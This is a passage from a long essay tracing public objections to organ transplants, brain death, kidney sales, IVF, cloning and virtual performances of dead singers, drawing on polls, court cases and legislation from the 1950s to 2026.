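Later cases suggest that people mind much less when a singer mimes to her own voice than to someone else's. Beyoncé used a recording of herself for the national anthem at President Obama's inauguration in January 2013. After about a week of complaints she admitted it and sang the anthem live to a room of reporters, and the complaints died down. At the opening of the Beijing Olympics in 2008, a nine-year-old girl mimed to the voice of a seven-year-old whom officials had thought less suitable to appear. The criticism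 was harsher and lasted longer, though some of it was about the treatment of the child. News reports favour people who are angry, so these episodes are weak evidence of how many ordinary viewers cared.

Some authorities objected to miming strongly enough to make rules against it. China's regulations on commercial performances, in force since 2005, forbid singers to deceive audiences by miming, and officials in Chengdu fined two singers under them in 2010. In 2023 fans accused the Taiwanese band Mayday of miming at concerts in Shanghai. The band's company denied the accusation, and the authorities opened an investigation. The Eurovision Song Contest has allowed recorded backing vocals since 2021 but still requires the lead singer to perform live.

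## Objections to organ transplants, 1954 to 2026

On 23 December 1954, surgeons in Boston led by Joseph Murray transplanted a healthy kidney from Ronald Herrick into his identical twin, Richard, who was dying of kidney disease. Richard lived for another eight years. Surgeons had taken it for granted that they should operate on a person only for that person's benefit, and Murray's team consulted clergy and lawyers before breaking that rule. When twins too young to give legal consent needed the operation, their doctors went to court in Massachusetts for permission. Judges granted it in 1957, reasoning that the healthy twin would also suffer if the sick one died.

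Since 1954, some people have objected to breaking up the body at all, some have doubted that donors are really dead, and some have accepted donation but not payment. The first objection has mostly faded, but people still argue about when a donor is dead, and almost every country still bans the sale of organs.

### The body and the heart

Christiaan Barnard transplanted a human heart in Cape Town on 3 December 1967, and his patient lived for 18 days. Many people thought of the heart as the source of a person's feelings or character. When the dentist Barney Clark received a permanent artificial heart in 1982, his wife wondered whether he would still be able to love her. But this idea did not lead to a lasting campaign against transplants. In a Gallup poll taken within weeks of Barnard's operation, about 70% of Americans said they would be willing to donate their organs after death, and by the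 early 1970s every state had passed a law letting adults do so by signing a card.

A more serious complaint was that heart transplants didn't work. Surgeons performed more than a hundred in 1968, but most of the patients died within months, and most hospitals stopped performing them. Science News' *50 years ago, a pessimistic view for heart transplants* (2018) reports that Barnard himself did not expect his patients to live five years. Better anti-rejection drugs revived the operation in the 1980s, and more than half of recipients now live for ten years.

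Most religious authorities accepted transplants fairly early. Pope Pius XII approved of taking tissue from the dead in 1956, and the Catholic catechism now calls donation after death noble. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a council of Muslim jurists, permitted transplants in 1988 on conditions that included a ban on selling organs. Orthodox rabbis still disagree about heart donation, mainly over whether the donor is dead.

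In November 1967 the Jehovah's Witnesses' magazine, *The Watchtower*, compared transplants to cannibalism, and members refused them. In March 1980 the magazine left the decision to each member's conscience. The Witnesses have made no such concession on transfusions of other people's blood, which they have refused since 1945, even when they are likely to die without one. They had condemned both transplants and transfusions as ways of eating part of another person, but the refusal of blood rests on Bible verses that tell believers to abstain from blood, and no verse mentions transplants. The Witnesses also teach the blood rule to every generation and send committees to negotiate with hospitals about it, much as the Hutterites went to court over photographs.

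Americans' approval of organ donation has barely moved in thirty years, because it was already nearly universal when the government began measuring it. The *2025 National Survey of Organ Donation Attitudes and Practices* (2025), from the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees transplants, reports support of 93.5% in 1993 and 92.7% in 2025. But the share of Americans who had given permission on a driving licence or donor card rose from 28% in 1993 to 53% by 2005, according to American City & County's *U.S. Public Is Taking Action to Support Organ Donation*. In 2025, 54% told HRSA that they had signed up, nine in ten of them through a motor vehicle office. Since approval hardly changed, the near doubling probably owes a lot to the convenience of signing up while renewing a licence.

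Some people still want to keep the body whole. HRSA found that one of the strongest predictors of opposing donation was the belief that a body should have all its parts at burial. Only 46% of respondents would donate their face. But only 4% of those who did not want to donate said nothing could lead them to sign up. People who refuse mostly do not try to stop others from donating.

### When a donor is dead

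Doctors used to declare people dead when their heart and breathing had permanently stopped. By the 1950s, ventilators could keep a patient's lungs working, and so the heart beating, after the whole brain had permanently stopped working, a condition now called brain death. The patient is still warm and has a pulse. Surgeons value organs from these donors because blood supplies the organs until they are removed.

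In August 1968 a Harvard Medical School committee, chaired by the anaesthetist Henry Beecher, proposed that doctors treat irreversible coma as death. The patient had to show no response even to intense pain, no reflexes, and no movement or breathing during three minutes off the ventilator. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity would help confirm the diagnosis. Doctors had to repeat the tests at least 24 hours later and rule out extreme cold and sedative drugs, which can mimic brain death. The committee argued that hopeless cases were a burden on families and hospitals, and that the old definition could cause controversy over obtaining organs. Critics have quoted the second reason ever since as evidence that doctors redefined death to obtain organs.

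American law accepted the new definition of death fairly quickly. Kansas adopted it in 1970, and most states later passed a model law under which a person is dead when either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain have irreversibly stopped. The nearest thing to a scandal in the country came in May 1968, when surgeons in Virginia took the heart of Bruce Tucker, a Black labourer with a head injury, without his family's permission. His brother sued, and a jury cleared the surgeons in 1972.

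Distrust remained in 2025. In HRSA's survey that year, 87% of Black respondents supported donation but only 36% had signed up, while 95% of white respondents supported it and 59% had signed up. Among all respondents who were willing to donate but hadn't registered, 16% said they were worried that doctors wouldn't treat them in an emergency.

Some religious families never accepted brain death. Since 1991 New Jersey has barred doctors from using it to declare death when that would violate the patient's religious beliefs. After doctors in California declared 13-year-old Jahi McMath brain-dead in 2013, her family moved her to New Jersey, where she stayed on a ventilator until 2018.

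### Japan's thirty years without heart transplants

In the same month as the Harvard report, the surgeon Juro Wada performed Japan's first heart transplant at Sapporo Medical College. The recipient died within three months. Other doctors then questioned whether he had needed a new heart, and whether anyone had properly confirmed that the donor was brain-dead. Critics accused Wada of murder. No court convicted him, but according to *Cultural sensitivity in brain death determination*, public apprehension about brain death has persisted. Surgeons in Japan did not transplant another heart until February 1999.

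People in Japan objected to taking organs from brain-dead donors, whose hearts were still beating, rather than to transplants in general. *Public appraisal of government efforts and participation intent in medico-ethical policymaking* dates the country's kidney transplants from 1956 and its first law on cornea transplants from 1957. Japan now has one of the highest rates of living kidney donation.

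Japan's parliament passed the Organ Transplant Act in 1997, after a decade of national debate. *Conscience in health care and the definitions of death* describes the act's unusual compromise. Brain death counted as death only for people who had agreed in writing to donate and whose families did not refuse. For everyone else, doctors had to wait for the heart to stop before declaring death. So if two patients were in the same condition, one could be legally dead and the other legally alive, depending on whether they had signed a form. The act also excluded donors under 15, so families of children who needed a heart had to look abroad.

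Japan's legislators revised the act in 2009. From July 2010, families could agree to donation if the patient had left no instructions, and children could become donors. *In-hospital systems for organ donation after brain death in Japan* reports 86 donations after brain death before the change and 1,064 in total by the end of 2024. The average rose from about seven a year to nearly seventy. Families gave consent in 79% of all the cases.

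Observers often attribute Japan's long delay to a cultural antipathy to brain death. The tenfold rise suggests that the written-consent rule also held donation down, since few people anywhere sign such forms. Even so, only about 600 of the roughly 16,000 people on Japan's waiting list receive an organ each year, and families can still veto a donation that the patient wanted. It is hard to say how much of this Wada caused. *Japanese Perception of Brain Death and Implications for New Medical Technologies* partly attributes Japan's tests for brain death, which are among the strictest in the world, to his case. Tucker's family raised a similar complaint in the same year, and the American surgeons won. Nobody watching in 1968 could have been confident that Wada's case would hold up a technology for thirty years while Tucker's would hardly matter.

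### Kentucky, and restarted blood flow

Many donors today are patients who are not brain-dead but have no prospect of recovery, and whose families have decided to end life support. Doctors withdraw the ventilator, wait for the heart to stop, and usually watch for five more minutes before declaring death. Surgeons then begin removing the organs.

This procedure caused a scandal in the United States. A Kentucky donation group had tried to retrieve organs from a man named TJ Hoover while he was "crying visibly", according to WKMS's *Kentucky organ donation group accused of ‘safety failures’ to be shut down* (2026). The federal Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) then examined 351 cases in which families had authorised donation but it had not gone ahead. In July 2025, the federal health department's press release *HRSA to Reform Organ Transplant System* reported that 103 of the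 cases had concerning features and that at least 28 patients might not have been dead when procurement began. The findings show that staff sometimes started too early, but not that surgeons killed anyone, because none of the 351 patients went on to donate.

In August 2026 the department began to decertify the group, now called Network for Hope, because its safety had not improved enough. The federal insurance agency, CMS, said it would stop covering the group's procurement costs from 3 November, though the group could appeal.

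More than 5,400 people in California took themselves off donor registries in the weeks after one newspaper report, and over 6,000 did so in Texas in July 2025, according to the Center for Health Journalism's *Here’s who suffers most when thousands opt out of organ donor lists*. The economist Alvin Roth, who helps design systems for matching kidney donors with patients, wrote in *Withdrawals from deceased donor registries* (2025) that none of the reported concerns had made him think of leaving the registry.

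Roach's *NKF Stands in Support of Patient Safety and Accountability* (2026) reports 170 million registered donors, and the removals were a tiny share of them. But Axios' *Kidney donations dip amid transplant scrutiny* (2026) reports that the number of kidneys from deceased donors fell in 2025 for the first time in more than a decade. So few removals could hardly have caused the fall by themselves. Families may also have refused more often, or donation groups may have become more cautious.

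Surgeons have adopted a technique, normothermic regional perfusion, that reopens the question of when a donor is dead. After doctors declare death, surgeons block the vessels that carry blood to the brain and pump warm, oxygenated blood through the abdomen or chest. Sometimes the heart starts beating again. *Reviving Organs, Redefining Death*, from the Christian bioethics centre CBHD, explains why this troubles people. Doctors declare the donor dead because circulation has permanently stopped, and surgeons then restart it. The technique yields more and healthier organs. Its defenders argue that the donor remains dead because blood never returns to the brain.

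OPTN (2023), the body that runs the American transplant system, found serious concerns that the technique breaks the dead donor rule, which lets surgeons take vital organs only from people who have already died. The American College of Physicians opposes the technique outright. OPTN has since said that if any sign of life appears, surgeons must stop and the medical team must resume the patient's care. In May 2026, Magee (2026) promised further work on the rules in *A Message to the OPTN Community*. When Stein (2026) covered new guidelines that November in *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'*, bioethicists were still questioning them.

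More than fifty years of familiarity with brain death have not ended the objection that brain-dead donors are still alive. Better ways of keeping organs fresh don't help, because they make the donor look more alive.

### Selling kidneys

In 1983 a Virginia doctor, Barry Jacobs, announced a plan to buy kidneys from healthy people, including poor people abroad, and sell them to patients. Congress responded with the National Organ Transplant Act of 1984, which made it a crime to transfer a human organ for "valuable consideration". Other countries passed similar bans.

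Iran is the only country where paying a kidney donor is legal. Since 1988 the state has paid donors a fixed sum, and recipients usually add a negotiated amount. Supporters credit the scheme with ending the waiting list by 1999. Critics dispute this and point out that most sellers are poor and that many have told researchers they regret selling.

Roth (2007), in *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets*, used the ban on organ sales as his main example of repugnance, a strong feeling that a transaction should not take place even between willing parties. He argued that repugnance limits markets as firmly as technology does. Unlike Kass, who treated revulsion as evidence that a practice is wrong, Roth treated it as a constraint that market designers have to work around.

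Repugnance can grow or fade. People once widely condemned lending money at interest and now accept it, but they find slavery far more repugnant than their ancestors did. Repugnance can also be very specific. Roth notes that in California it is a crime to kill a horse for people to eat but apparently legal to sell horse meat as pet food. He concludes that repugnance can last a very long time, but that laws based on it can change quickly once the feeling changes.

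Roth's work on kidney exchange depended on finding out what people would tolerate. If a wife wants to give her husband a kidney but has the wrong blood type, an exchange matches the couple with another in the same position, and each donor gives a kidney to the other's partner. Both donors get something valuable in return, yet hardly anyone finds this repugnant. Congress confirmed in 2007 that exchanges do not break the 1984 law.

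### What the public thinks about payment

American polls show less opposition to paying organ donors than the law would suggest. *55 Percent Favor Financially Compensating Organ Donors* (Ekins 2012) reported majority support for letting healthy people sell organs under medical supervision. In HRSA's surveys, the share who said payment would make them more likely to donate after death rose from 12% in 1993 to 25% in 2012 and 41% in 2025. Some of the rise after 2012 may come from the switch to a partly online survey, since people more readily admit to wanting money when no interviewer is listening, but the share had already doubled between 1993 and 2012, when all the interviews were by telephone.

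Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2019), in *Paying for Kidneys?*, tested why people oppose paying kidney donors. In late 2017 they surveyed 2,666 American adults, chosen to match the population by sex, age, race and education. Each respondent read about the kidney shortage and considered one of eight schemes for paying living donors. The schemes varied in whether a public agency or the recipient paid, whether the payment was $30,000 or $100,000, and whether it came as cash or in a form such as tax credits or tuition vouchers. Respondents chose between their scheme and the existing system five times, as the number of transplants the scheme would produce rose from about 19,000 a year, roughly the current number, to 38,000, enough for every patient.

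Support for payment averaged 57% when the scheme produced no extra transplants and about 70% when it met the whole need. Of the respondents, 46% favoured payment in every scenario and 21% always opposed it. Another 18% opposed payment when the gain in transplants was small but favoured it once the gain was large enough. About 4.5% switched the other way, and 11% answered in no consistent pattern.

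The amount and form of payment made little difference to support, but who paid mattered a lot. As the number of transplants increased, support rose from 64% to 77% when a public agency paid and from 49% to 63% when the recipient paid. Schemes in which recipients paid would have needed to produce about 57 percentage points more transplants to match the support for public payment. Half the respondents also rated their scheme on six moral questions, such as whether it exploited donors or violated human dignity. Their main worry was that making patients pay for a kidney would be unfair to them.

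Respondents were answering a hypothetical question, so Elias and colleagues added a test with real money. They offered most respondents an extra dollar for letting the researchers give a dollar to a foundation that favours compensating donors. Among those who had opposed payment in every scenario, 21% agreed, compared with 43% of everyone else. Most of the firm opponents therefore made a small but real sacrifice to avoid helping the cause.

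Even the firm opponents seem to have been responding partly to the details. The share who opposed payment in every scenario was 10% when a public agency provided a $30,000 non-cash payment, but 30% when the recipient provided a $100,000 non-cash payment. The researchers assigned the schemes at random, so many of the people who seemed firmly opposed must have been objecting to the particular terms rather than to payment itself.

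### Why the ban has lasted

Admiration for donors probably helps keep the ban on organ sales in place. People admire donors because they give something of great value for nothing, and payment would make the gift a sale. Payment would also change who gives. In a Marist Poll survey of 516 adults (2016), 24% of people earning less than $50,000 a year said they would be likely to sell a kidney, twice the share among those earning more. Someone can think a stranger who donates a kidney is a hero and also think that a poor man who sells one to pay his rent has been wronged.

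The ban's defenders are also better organised than its critics. The World Health Organization opposes payment, and transplant doctors from around the world condemned organ trafficking in the 2008 Declaration of Istanbul. No similar body of doctors or patients has campaigned as hard for legalisation, even though most respondents in the experiment supported some payment scheme.

Because paying for organs is illegal, Americans also have no chance to get used to it or to see whether the feared harms happen. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made this complaint in support of a 2022 bill, which Congress did not pass, to authorise government-run trials of compensation. It argued that without evidence people fall back on ideology.

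Payment for donors' costs has been easier to win. Federal funds can now cover travel, lost wages and childcare for some living donors, and New York passed a law in 2022 to reimburse its residents. The End Kidney Deaths Act, which members of Congress reintroduced in 2025, would go further by giving people who donate a kidney to a stranger a tax credit of $10,000 a year for five years. It had not become law by the end of 2025. The credit would be a non-cash payment from the government, much like the scheme that drew the fewest firm opponents in the experiment.

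## Objections to IVF, 1969 to 2026

In IVF, doctors remove eggs from a woman's ovaries and fertilise them with sperm in a laboratory dish. They then place one or more of the embryos in her uterus, where a pregnancy can develop as usual.

In 1969, the British physiologist Robert Edwards and the gynaecologist Patrick Steptoe reported fertilising human eggs in a dish. The first child conceived this way, Louise Brown, was born in 1978. Critics said that conception outside the body was unnatural, that the procedure might harm the child, and that doctors would throw embryos away. Most people have stopped worrying about whether IVF is natural or safe for the children, but Americans are split over discarded embryos today much as they were in 1978.

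### Before the first birth

Writers who want to show that the public once recoiled from IVF usually cite a 1969 Harris poll. In Reason's *From Yuck to Yippee*, the science writer Ronald Bailey reports that a majority of Americans then thought producing test-tube babies was "against God's will". He gives neither the question nor the percentages, and other writers tend to repeat the phrase without them. The phrase sounds more like a statement the pollster asked people to accept or reject than something most of them would have volunteered. Respondents may also have imagined something quite different from IVF. A 1969 *Life* cover, described in the University of Cambridge's history of magazine covers, showed a fetus in a Petri dish with its umbilical cord and placenta. The poll is weak evidence that Americans objected to the treatment doctors later offered.

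Scholars had more specific worries. The Ethics Advisory Board, the federal panel deciding whether the government should fund IVF research, collected papers in *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979). In one of them, the bioethicist LeRoy Walters ranked twelve issues by his impression of how often writers on ethics had raised them. Risk to the child came first, the status of the embryo second and naturalness ninth.

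Leon Kass, who later wrote *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, argued in 1971 that nobody could ethically choose unknown hazards for a child while also choosing to give the child life. A 1972 U.S. House of Representatives report quoted him and warned that the worst result might be a "horribly malformed individual". Researchers had tried IVF on few animals and had only preliminary results from monkeys. The American Medical Association called for a moratorium on placing IVF embryos in women. Kass later acknowledged that his argument was odd, because the only way to spare the child these hazards is for the child never to exist.

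The Protestant theologian Paul Ramsey didn't think safety tests would be enough. He told the federal panel that policy should not allow IVF, "not now, not ever", in testimony that the anti-abortion group Americans United for Life (2021) has since republished. His objection did not depend on IVF's consequences, whereas better evidence could have changed the medical association's position.

The critics had some success in the United States. According to Time's *The First Test-Tube Baby*, a 1975 federal order barred the health department from funding IVF experiments without the approval of a national ethics board, and the department didn't appoint the board until January 1978. Almost all American research on human eggs stopped.

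### Two weeks after the birth

Gallup interviewed Americans from 4 to 7 August 1978, less than two weeks after Louise Brown was born. *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization* (Kiefer, 2003) reports that 60% of the 2,684 adults interviewed favoured the procedure and 28% opposed it, though the tables Gallup published in 1978 put opposition at 27%. In the same poll, 53% said they would be willing to undergo IVF if they wanted a child and couldn't otherwise have one, and 36% said they would not.

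Gallup's wording may have increased reported support for IVF. Interviewers explained that a doctor had fertilised a woman's egg with her husband's sperm, and that the embryo had grown inside her and been "born like other babies". They then said that some people opposed the operation as "not natural", while others favoured it because it would let a husband and wife have a child they otherwise could not have. Respondents chose the view closer to their own. They were choosing between an abstract complaint and sympathy for a couple, and neither answer fitted people worried about birth defects or discarded embryos.

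Another poll from the same weekend allows a rough check. Louis Harris and Associates telephoned 1,501 women for *Parents* magazine between 4 and 6 August, and 52% approved of the procedure, 24% disapproved and 24% were unsure. Among the women in Gallup's sample, 61% were in favour and 29% against. So Gallup's explanation seems to have led undecided people to take a position, about two to one in favour, and probably didn't turn opponents into supporters.

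Approval in the Harris poll was also conditional. While 85% of the women said IVF should be available to married couples who couldn't otherwise have children, only 21% said the same of unmarried couples and 11% of lesbians or homosexuals. Sixty-three percent wanted to prohibit IVF until further testing had shown its effect on birth defects. Among women who disapproved, 47% objected that the procedure was unnatural. This was the most common reason given, although scholars had seldom made that argument.

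Familiarity can't explain a majority this early. Bernard Barber, a sociologist who advised the board, wrote that the debate of the early 1970s had stayed within "small and knowledgeable elites" until the Brown birth. Within days, 93% of Americans had heard of the birth. They had seen an apparently healthy baby and two delighted parents, but they had little experience of IVF itself. The 1969 and 1978 polls asked such different questions that they can't show whether the baby changed people's minds. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Happy Birthday Louise* argues that some people rewrite this history, and that the first reaction to Louise Brown was wonder and hope. The 1978 polls mostly support this, though her family also received hate mail.

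Younger people were more favourable, as we would expect if some opposition was novelty aversion. Gallup found 71% support among people under 30 and 47% among those aged 50 or over. But support also rose with education, from 30% among people who had only been to grade school to 74% among those who had been to college. Older Americans had spent fewer years in school, so education may explain some of the age gap.

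### How approval grew

The best evidence of change over time comes from Australia, where pollsters asked the same question repeatedly. *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* (Kovacs, Morgan and colleagues, 2003) reports 14 surveys of about 1,000 people each between July 1981 and November 2001. Interviewers asked whether people approved of IVF, which they also called "the test-tube baby method", to help infertile married couples. Two of the researchers, Gabor Kovacs and Carl Wood, were IVF doctors, but a polling company did the interviewing.

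Australians' approval of IVF was 77% in 1981, fell by eight points the next year, and reached 86% in 2001. The researchers suggest that publicity about discarded embryos may have caused the dip. Approval averaged about 75% in surveys from July 1982 to January 1997 and nearly 86% from October 2000 onwards. It rose only modestly over twenty years of familiarity because most Australians had approved from the start.

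Australians changed their minds much more about uses of IVF that Americans had rejected in 1978. Approval of donor sperm for lesbian women rose from 7% in 1993 to 31% in 2000. Approval of letting couples donate spare embryos to other couples rose from 45% in 1982 to 65% in 1993, but disapproval was 30% in both years, so all the net growth came from people who had been undecided. A forecaster who looked only at approval would have thought the opposition was shrinking.

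In 1993, 53% of Australians approved of a woman carrying another couple's baby as a favour, but only 30% approved if she was paid. Similarly, people admire kidney donors but object to kidney sellers.

In the United States, a 2013 Pew poll reported by The Conversation found that 12% of people considered using IVF morally wrong and 46% did not consider it a moral issue. The article compares the 12% with the 28% who opposed IVF in a 1978 Gallup poll, but Gallup's respondents were choosing between two opinions, not judging whether IVF was wrong. According to Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos*, 82% called IVF morally acceptable in May 2024 and 10% morally wrong. Beliefnet gives the sample as 1,024 adults, with a margin of error of four points. Gallup had not included IVF in its annual survey of moral opinions before, so it has no trend to report. Its *Moral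 Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors*, on the May 2026 survey, has no newer figure for IVF.

The fear that IVF would harm the child faded because of evidence rather than habit. By 2017 more than five million children had been born through IVF worldwide, and researchers had studied many of them. They found somewhat higher rates of premature birth and birth defects, partly because doctors often transferred several embryos at once, which produced twins and triplets, and partly because infertile parents differ from other parents. They didn't find the catastrophe that critics had feared in 1972. Kass had softened his position by the time he addressed the federal panel. He now thought it enough for the risks of IVF to match those of ordinary conception, since a stricter standard would treat infertile couples unfairly, but he did not think researchers had yet shown that the risks matched.

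### Discarded embryos

Doctors usually fertilise more eggs than they transfer, and patients must decide whether to freeze, donate or discard the remaining embryos. In the 1978 Harris poll, 45% of women would have let doctors fertilise several eggs and discard all but one embryo, while 40% would not. In Gallup's 2024 poll, 49% of adults called destroying frozen IVF embryos morally acceptable and 43% called it wrong. The questions differ, and Harris interviewed only women, but those in favour led by five points in 1978 and six in 2024. Over those 46 years, IVF became an ordinary treatment and approval of IVF itself rose by some twenty points.

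Many people who object to destroying embryos don't object to IVF. Since 82% of Americans accept IVF and 43% call destroying embryos wrong, at least a quarter must hold both views. *Embryonic Politics* (Silber Mohamed, 2018) used the 2013 Pew data to compare opinions on abortion, embryonic stem cell research and IVF, all of which can involve destroying embryos. The most devout respondents and evangelical Protestants were the most likely to call all three wrong. But religion was most closely related to views of abortion and least to views of IVF, which Silber Mohamed attributes to the different results of the procedures. People seem to judge the loss of an embryo less harshly when the purpose is to have a child.

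Many people also lack firm opinions on what the law should do. AP-NORC's *Most support protecting access to IVF* (2024) found that a quarter of adults favoured making it illegal to destroy IVF embryos, about a third opposed this, and four in ten had no view either way.

Organised opposition is firmer. In 1987 the Vatican condemned IVF even when a married couple uses its own eggs and sperm and no embryo is lost, because the technique separates conception from the sexual act. Improving the treatment cannot answer that objection. The objection has never had much influence on lay Catholics, 56% of whom favoured IVF in 1978, but the Church still teaches it. The anti-abortion group Live Action responded to Gallup's 2024 poll by saying that IVF can "never" be morally acceptable.

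Southern Baptists, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, took up the issue much later. In June 2024 their annual convention passed a resolution stating that IVF "most often engages in the destruction of embryonic human life" (quoted in Beliefnet). The resolution urged members to use only methods that respect the embryo's right to life, which could permit IVF for couples who transfer every embryo they create.

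Four months earlier, Alabama's Supreme Court had ruled that frozen embryos were children under a state wrongful death law, in a case brought by IVF patients whose embryos were destroyed when an intruder in a clinic dropped them. Clinics in the state stopped offering IVF for fear of similar liability. Within weeks the legislature passed a law to protect them, with support from members who thought of embryos as children but weren't willing to lose the clinics.

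Some countries have partly settled the objection by law. Britain's 1990 act requires clinics to be licensed and patients to consent in writing to what happens to their embryos, and it bans keeping an embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Germany's law of the same year forbids doctors to fertilise more eggs than they intend to transfer in one cycle. Walters had expected something similar in 1978, when he suggested that clinics could freeze spare eggs and fertilise one at a time. The United States has no comparable national rule for clinics, although Congress refuses to fund research that destroys embryos. In 1979 the federal board concluded that an embryo deserved "profound respect" but not necessarily the full rights of a person. Silber Mohamed reports that heavy public criticism followed and that the federal government has mostly stayed out of the subject since.

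### Kass and the argument from repugnance

Kass used people's feelings as evidence long before he wrote about cloning. In his paper for the federal board, he observed that people don't hold funerals after an early miscarriage, which suggested to him that they don't regard even a fetus as fully one of them. But he thought they would recoil from eating embryos as a delicacy, a "human caviar", which suggested to him that an embryo is more than meat.

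He concluded that embryos deserve respect, though they don't necessarily have a right to life. He thought IVF for a married couple using their own eggs and sperm was compatible with that respect, even if some embryos died, because many embryos also die in natural conception. He objected to creating embryos for experiments. He opposed federal funding but didn't want a ban, and he worried that the reasons people gave for IVF would also justify surrogate mothers, commercial embryo banks and eventually cloning.

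In the same paper Kass admitted that he opposed IVF less strongly than he once had. Although he had thought carefully about IVF, he couldn't decide whether he now understood it better or had only become callous through "too much thought and experience". A colleague told him that the change showed how people get used to their technological nightmares.

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult's cell. Kass published *The Wisdom of Repugnance* that June. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

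1. Most people are horrified by the idea of cloning a human being, for example by the thought of a woman giving birth to her own genetic twin.
2. Revulsion is not an argument, and people have got over some revulsions.
3. In crucial cases, however, revulsion expresses an understanding of wrong that nobody can fully put into words. Few people could give an adequate argument against incest between a consenting father and adult daughter, and few think this makes their horror suspect.
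4. Revulsion at cloning is one of these cases. People aren't reacting to its strangeness but to a violation of things they rightly hold dear, such as the link between sex, having children and being a parent.
5. People who want to clone human beings must therefore justify it, and in the meantime the law should forbid it.

Kass also gave ordinary arguments. He thought a clone would live in the shadow of a life already lived, that cloning would turn having children into manufacture, and that parents would impose a blueprint on a child who could not consent.

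The usual reply is that such feelings have been a poor guide in the past. Bailey lists contraceptives, whose distribution became a federal crime in 1873, and artificial insemination with donor sperm, which the Archbishop of Canterbury wanted to outlaw in 1958. Both are now ordinary. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum added the more serious charge that people have used disgust to justify persecuting Jews, women and homosexuals. On this view, disgust reveals something about the person who feels it, but only an identifiable harm can show that a practice is wrong.

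Kass's defenders answer that people have also reasoned their way to bad conclusions, as when educated people in the early twentieth century argued for sterilising those they considered unfit. They add that critics of repugnance choose their examples from revulsions people have already abandoned and leave out those nearly everybody still trusts, such as horror at cannibalism. The philosopher Mary Midgley argued that a strong feeling often contains a thought the person hasn't yet worked out, so it is more sensible to work out the thought than to dismiss the feeling.

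This seems a fair defence of taking repugnance seriously. It doesn't help much with the fourth step, on which the whole argument depends, because horror at cannibalism and horror at artificial insemination presumably felt much the same to the people who had them. Kass needed some way to show that cloning belongs with cannibalism, and the feeling can't provide one. His other arguments might, but then his case would rest on those arguments instead of on repugnance.

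### Human cloning

Revulsion at human cloning has lasted so far. Gallup has asked about it almost every year since 2001, when 7% of Americans called cloning humans morally acceptable and 88% called it morally wrong. Acceptance rose to 16% in 2018 and fell to 9% by May 2026, when 86% called it wrong. Most of these changes are small enough to be sampling error. Gallup's *Adultery, Cloning Still Seen as Most Immoral Behaviors* (2025) lists human cloning among seven practices that fewer than half of Republicans and of Democrats accept.

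Americans' support for cloning also depended on its purpose. In a May 2002 Gallup poll, 8% favoured cloning meant to produce the birth of a human being, while 59% favoured cloning organs or body parts for transplants.

IVF and cloning are hard to compare, because nobody is known to have cloned a person. Opinion of cloning has stayed the same for 25 years, but people have had no healthy child, grateful parents or ordinary practice to get used to. The objection to cloning therefore can't yet be called durable in the way the objection to discarding embryos can. Bailey predicts that most people will accept cloning once the first healthy clone is born, as they accepted IVF. His only poll from before the first IVF birth is the one from 1969, and the majority who then thought test-tube babies were against God's will may well have been smaller and less settled than the 88% who called cloning wrong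 in 2001.

Animal cloning is a partial test of Bailey's prediction, because it works and companies sell it to farmers and pet owners. The share of Americans who called it acceptable rose from 31% in 2001 to 40% in 2018, then fell to a record low of 27% in 2026. Acceptance of birth control also fell to a record low that year, so some of the latest drop may have little to do with cloning. But nearly thirty years after Dolly, and with no human child involved, 64% of Americans still say that cloning animals is wrong. Few of them have knowingly met a cloned animal, so cloning is still unfamiliar to them.

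## Objections to dead and virtual performers on stage, 2009 to 2026

People have not had the chance to get used to human cloning, but since 2009 they have been able to buy tickets to concerts by singers who are not physically present. One of the singers is fictional, several are dead, and four are living people who no longer tour. Critics of the shows with dead singers say that the spectacle is ghoulish and that the dead person did not consent to it. These are different objections, although critics often make both at once.

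### How the shows work

Promoters call these shows hologram concerts, but as AUT's *Holograms and AI reinvigorating music* points out, a true hologram is a three-dimensional image that people can view from any side. Most shows with dead singers use Pepper's ghost, a theatre trick from the 1860s. *Holographic ABBA*, a study of how fans reacted to the Swedish band's virtual show, explains that technicians project a flat moving picture onto a clear screen tilted at 45 degrees. Spectators can see real musicians through the screen, so the singer seems to stand among them. Producers usually film a body double, add the singer's likeness by computer, and play the original vocals. ABBA Voyage instead shows its avatars on LED screens with 65 million pixels, accompanied by a live band, according to The Conversation.

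Audiences know that the singer is absent, and producers joke about it. At the 2012 Coachella festival, an image of the rapper Tupac Shakur greeted the crowd by the festival's name, although he had died three years before the first Coachella. The avatar of ABBA's Benny Andersson tells the crowd, "This is really me, I just look very good for my age." Unlike Milli Vanilli's fans, these audiences know whose voice they are hearing, but they can't tell from watching whether a dead singer would have wanted the show.

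### A singer who never existed

Hatsune Miku is a cartoon teenager. The Japanese company Crypton Future Media created her in 2007 to sell software that sings whatever notes and words a customer enters. The actress Saki Fujita recorded her voice for the software. Fans wrote thousands of songs for her. She appeared on a transparent screen at a festival near Tokyo in August 2009, opened for Lady Gaga in 2014 and performed at Coachella in 2024.

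Western journalists have treated Hatsune Miku as a curiosity, but she has not provoked a moral campaign. One of the louder complaints came from her own fans in 2024, when her North American tour replaced the transparent screen with an ordinary LED one. Some demanded refunds because they wanted a better illusion. Her audiences are mostly people who already love her, so her success is weak evidence of what the wider public would accept.

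### Singers who had died

Shakur's image performed two songs at Coachella beside Dr. Dre and Snoop Dogg, who had known him. His mother, who controlled his estate, reportedly approved. In May 2014 an image of Michael Jackson, who had died five years earlier, performed at the Billboard Music Awards.

Fernandes's *Posthumous events* compares the YouTube comments on the two performances, about 55,000 on Shakur's and 46,000 on Jackson's. Commenters received Shakur more warmly. Many of Jackson's admirers were torn, including one who loved him but found the image "morbid, soulless, empty". Fernandes suggests that the quality of the simulation made the difference. It may also have helped that Shakur appeared with living friends. YouTube commenters are unusually keen to give an opinion, however. aytm's *Hologram Performances Survey* (2014), run on the company's own online panel the day after the awards,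 found that 66% of those who had seen Jackson's image liked it and 17% did not. Of all respondents, 55% definitely or probably wanted more such performances.

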